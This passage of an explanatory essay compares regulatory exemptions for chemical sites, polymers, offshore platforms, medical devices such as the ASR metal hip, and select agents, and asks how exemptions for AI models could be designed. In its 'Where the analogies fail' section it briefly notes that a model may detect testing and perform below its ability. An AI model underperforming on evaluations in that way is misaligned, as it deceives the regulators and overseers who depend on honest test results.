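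Authorities do use a smaller exemption in the same directive. A site with large quantities of dangerous substances normally needs an external emergency plan, which tells the emergency services and other authorities what to do if an accident affects people outside the site. The authority can waive the plan if it gives reasons, most commonly that an accident would not reach beyond the site boundary. The operator must still write a safety report, which the authority relies on when deciding whether to waive the plan. This is a good model for giving AI developers lighter duties, because the regulator removes a duty that would serve no purpose but still requires the report that would show if the waiver was a mistake.

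### Molecules too large to absorb

In the United States, a company normally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical. The polymer exemption, at 40 CFR 723.250, removes this duty for many polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics and paints. The main physical reason is that very large molecules don't easily pass through cell membranes.

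A polymer can qualify if its average molecular weight is at least 10,000 daltons (a hydrogen atom weighs about one dalton). A polymer with a high average can still contain many small molecules, so the rule also requires that less than 2 per cent of the material be below 500 daltons and less than 5 per cent below 1,000. Polymers with an average between 1,000 and 10,000 daltons can have more small molecules, but the rule limits their chemically reactive groups. Some polyesters can qualify because they are made only from ingredients on an approved list.

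The manufacturer decides for itself whether its polymer qualifies. It has to keep records supporting the decision for five years and report to the EPA by the end of January in the year after it first uses the exemption. California's bill would also have let developers certify their own exemptions. Self-certification is less worrying for polymers than for AI models, because another laboratory can measure a polymer's molecular weight and should get roughly the same answer. Two teams testing the same AI model can get very different answers depending on how hard they try.

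The EPA has still had to correct the exemption. The rule excludes polymers that break down substantially, since the pieces might be small enough to absorb. In 1995 the agency also excluded large polymers that soak up water, after rats that inhaled one developed lung tumours. The molecules had done harm without having to enter cells. In 2010 it excluded polymers containing certain fluorinated groups because they might release long-lasting chemicals as they degraded, so the agency could no longer conclude that they were safe. Companies already making them under the exemption had two years to stop or go through the normal review.

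Even an exemption based on a simple physical property turned out to cover polymers that were not harmless. The EPA removed a whole class of them from the exemption at once, without proving a separate case against each manufacturer. An AI regulator would need the same power, so that if researchers found that a new fine-tuning method made a certain type of small model dangerous, it could end the exemption for every model of that type.

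### Reviews on oil platforms

Offshore operators in Britain use safety cases to get permission to operate, not an exemption. In the case, the operator describes the installation, assesses the risks and explains how it manages safety, to show that it has controlled the major accident hazards. The installation may not operate until the regulator accepts the case.

Under the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015, an operator must thoroughly review its safety case at least every five years, or sooner if the regulator tells it to, and send the regulator a summary. If the operator wants to change something that would make the case materially different, the regulator must accept the revised case first. The scheduled review can uncover slow corrosion or take account of new engineering knowledge, and the acceptance requirement covers planned changes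 such as installing a new drilling system.

The first regulations, in 1992, required operators to resubmit their cases every three years. New regulations in 2005 replaced this with the five-yearly review. Longer intervals suit a steel structure whose owner needs approval for major changes, but five years would be far too long for most AI models. But a short interval only helps if somebody carries out the checks. Authorities are supposed to test external emergency plans for European chemical sites at least every three years, but the European Commission reports that in 2022 they had not done so for 21 per cent of the plans. Most blamed the pandemic, and some said they lacked staff or money.

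### Metal hips

US medical-device law shows what can go wrong when a regulator clears a product by comparing it with an earlier one. Since 1976 a company has been able to sell many new devices by showing the FDA that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, but it can have different technical features if the company shows that it is as safe and effective and that those features raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Companies usually rely on laboratory tests and often don't need a clinical trial.

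The first predicates were devices already on sale in 1976, and the FDA had not reviewed most of them for safety. Congress meant the riskiest types to go through full approval eventually, but allowed companies to use the comparison route until the FDA required full applications. The FDA did not require them for metal-on-metal hips until 2016.

An artificial hip has a ball fixed to the thigh bone and a cup fixed to the pelvis. In many designs the cup has a plastic lining, but in a metal-on-metal hip the metal ball moves directly against a metal cup. Manufacturers hoped these hips would last longer in active patients. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling one called the ASR XL in the United States in 2005 without first testing it in a clinical trial.

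The ASR XL's cup was shallower than usual, which made the ball more likely to press on the rim. The rubbing released particles of cobalt and chromium into the surrounding tissue. In some patients the tissue or bone was so badly damaged that surgeons had to replace the implant. DePuy withdrew the product in Australia in 2009, after the country's joint-replacement registry reported a high failure rate, and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then about 93,000 people had received an ASR hip. According to the registry for England and Wales, about 13 per cent of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years. British guidance at the time expected no more than 10 per cent in ten years. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of American claims.

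In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's regulatory ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. The devices included early metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, a type that surgeons had largely abandoned. A company could cite one earlier device for the shape of the cup and another for the metal bearing, although none had combined the two in the same way.

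Small differences can add up even if every comparison is honest. Suppose laboratory tests can't detect that a new implant is 10 per cent more likely to fail than its predicate. If the first implant fails in 4 per cent of patients, the second might fail in 4.4 per cent and the third in 4.84 per cent. After ten steps, the failure rate would be 4 × 1.1^10, or about 10.4 per cent. A direct comparison between the first and last implants would reveal the increase.

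California's proposed comparison between AI models had the same weakness. Another danger is that a developer might compare different abilities of its model with different exempt models, showing that it is no better at biology than one and no better at working independently than another. If neither older model had both abilities, the comparisons would provide little evidence about whether the new model could plan and carry out a biological attack.

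A regulator could stop the drift by comparing every model with the original model that experts tested in full. If the total allowance is 10 per cent, the tenth model has to be within 10 per cent of the first. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this, since it lets a company compare new models with one accepted after a full risk assessment. But if the original model becomes dangerous as people learn to get more out of it, all the models that are "no stronger" than it may become dangerous too.

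The regulator also needs to know which exemptions depend on which earlier ones. In the United States, after a company voluntarily recalls a medical device, new devices can still be cleared by comparison with it, and those already cleared that way don't automatically lose their clearance. An AI regulator that withdraws an exemption should immediately review every model whose own exemption relied on it.

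The comparison route saves a great deal of work. The FDA clears thousands of devices a year this way, and a clinical trial for every new type of bandage or wheelchair would be a waste. But the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded in 2011 that the route could not generally show that a device was safe and effective, because it compared new devices with older ones that often lacked evidence of either. It recommended replacing the route. For AI, comparison seems reasonable for models far below any dangerous level, because a few errors in the same direction would still leave a large safety margin.

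### Where the analogies fail

An AI model has no property like a chemical's molecular weight that can be measured to support an exemption. A biologist can identify the gene that a weakened strain is missing and explain why the strain can't cause disease without it, but the power-grid developer can point only to exercises its model failed. Filtering information out of the training data would be more like removing a gene, but a model with a search tool could look that information up.

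The older exemptions also depend on knowing how the harm happens. An engineer can calculate the largest possible release from a sealed drum of chemicals, and then work out who would be in danger. No similar calculation is possible for a model, because the most damage it could help someone cause depends on who is using it and what else they have. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, which a strain of plague can't do in an animal test.

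Mistakes are easier to find in the older fields. Joint registries could detect the failure of the ASR hip implant because surgeons had put it into tens of thousands of people and recorded the later operations. A regulator can't wait for a failure rate if the feared harm from an AI model is a single nationwide blackout. Minor incidents might give some warning, which is one reason to keep incident reporting even for exempt models.

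The largest difference between AI models and exempted germs or polymers is probably how easily people can modify them. Restoring the virulence of a weakened germ takes a laboratory and a trained biologist, who usually has an employer and colleagues, but someone can fine-tune an open-weight model alone on rented computers and share the result with thousands of strangers. AI models are more like germs than polymers in that people can make more copies of them, but copying a model is much easier than growing a germ.

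### Lapse on modification

The most useful rule to copy is that an exemption ends when a change restores the danger. Applied to AI, the exemption for version 2.1 of the power-grid developer's model would not cover a copy that someone has trained to be good at hacking, however little computation the training used. Whoever made that copy would take on the duties of a developer of a dangerous model. The original could stay exempt unless the change was so easy to make that it showed the original finding was wrong.

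The rule would work well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer controls the weights and tools. It would also cover a company that fine-tunes an exempt open-weight model and sells the result. But criminals would ignore the rule and many hobbyists would not know about it, so an open-weight model would still need a wide safety margin.

Judging a change by its effect is also difficult in practice. A biologist who puts a virulence gene back knows what that gene does, but someone who fine-tunes a model on programming exercises may not realise that it has become better at breaking into networks. The law could require a few standard tests after certain kinds of change, such as training on hacking material or connecting the model to tools for running attacks. A company that makes such a change to an exempt model should treat the exemption as suspended until it has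 the results.

The select-agent scheme's public list of exclusions is also worth copying. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* names the excluded strains, so any laboratory can check whether its own strain is one of them. The EU's AI Act requires no equivalent list of models whose providers have successfully argued for an exemption. If a public list gave the exact version of each exempt model and the changes that would end its exemption, people who build on a model could tell when they were about to lose the exemption.
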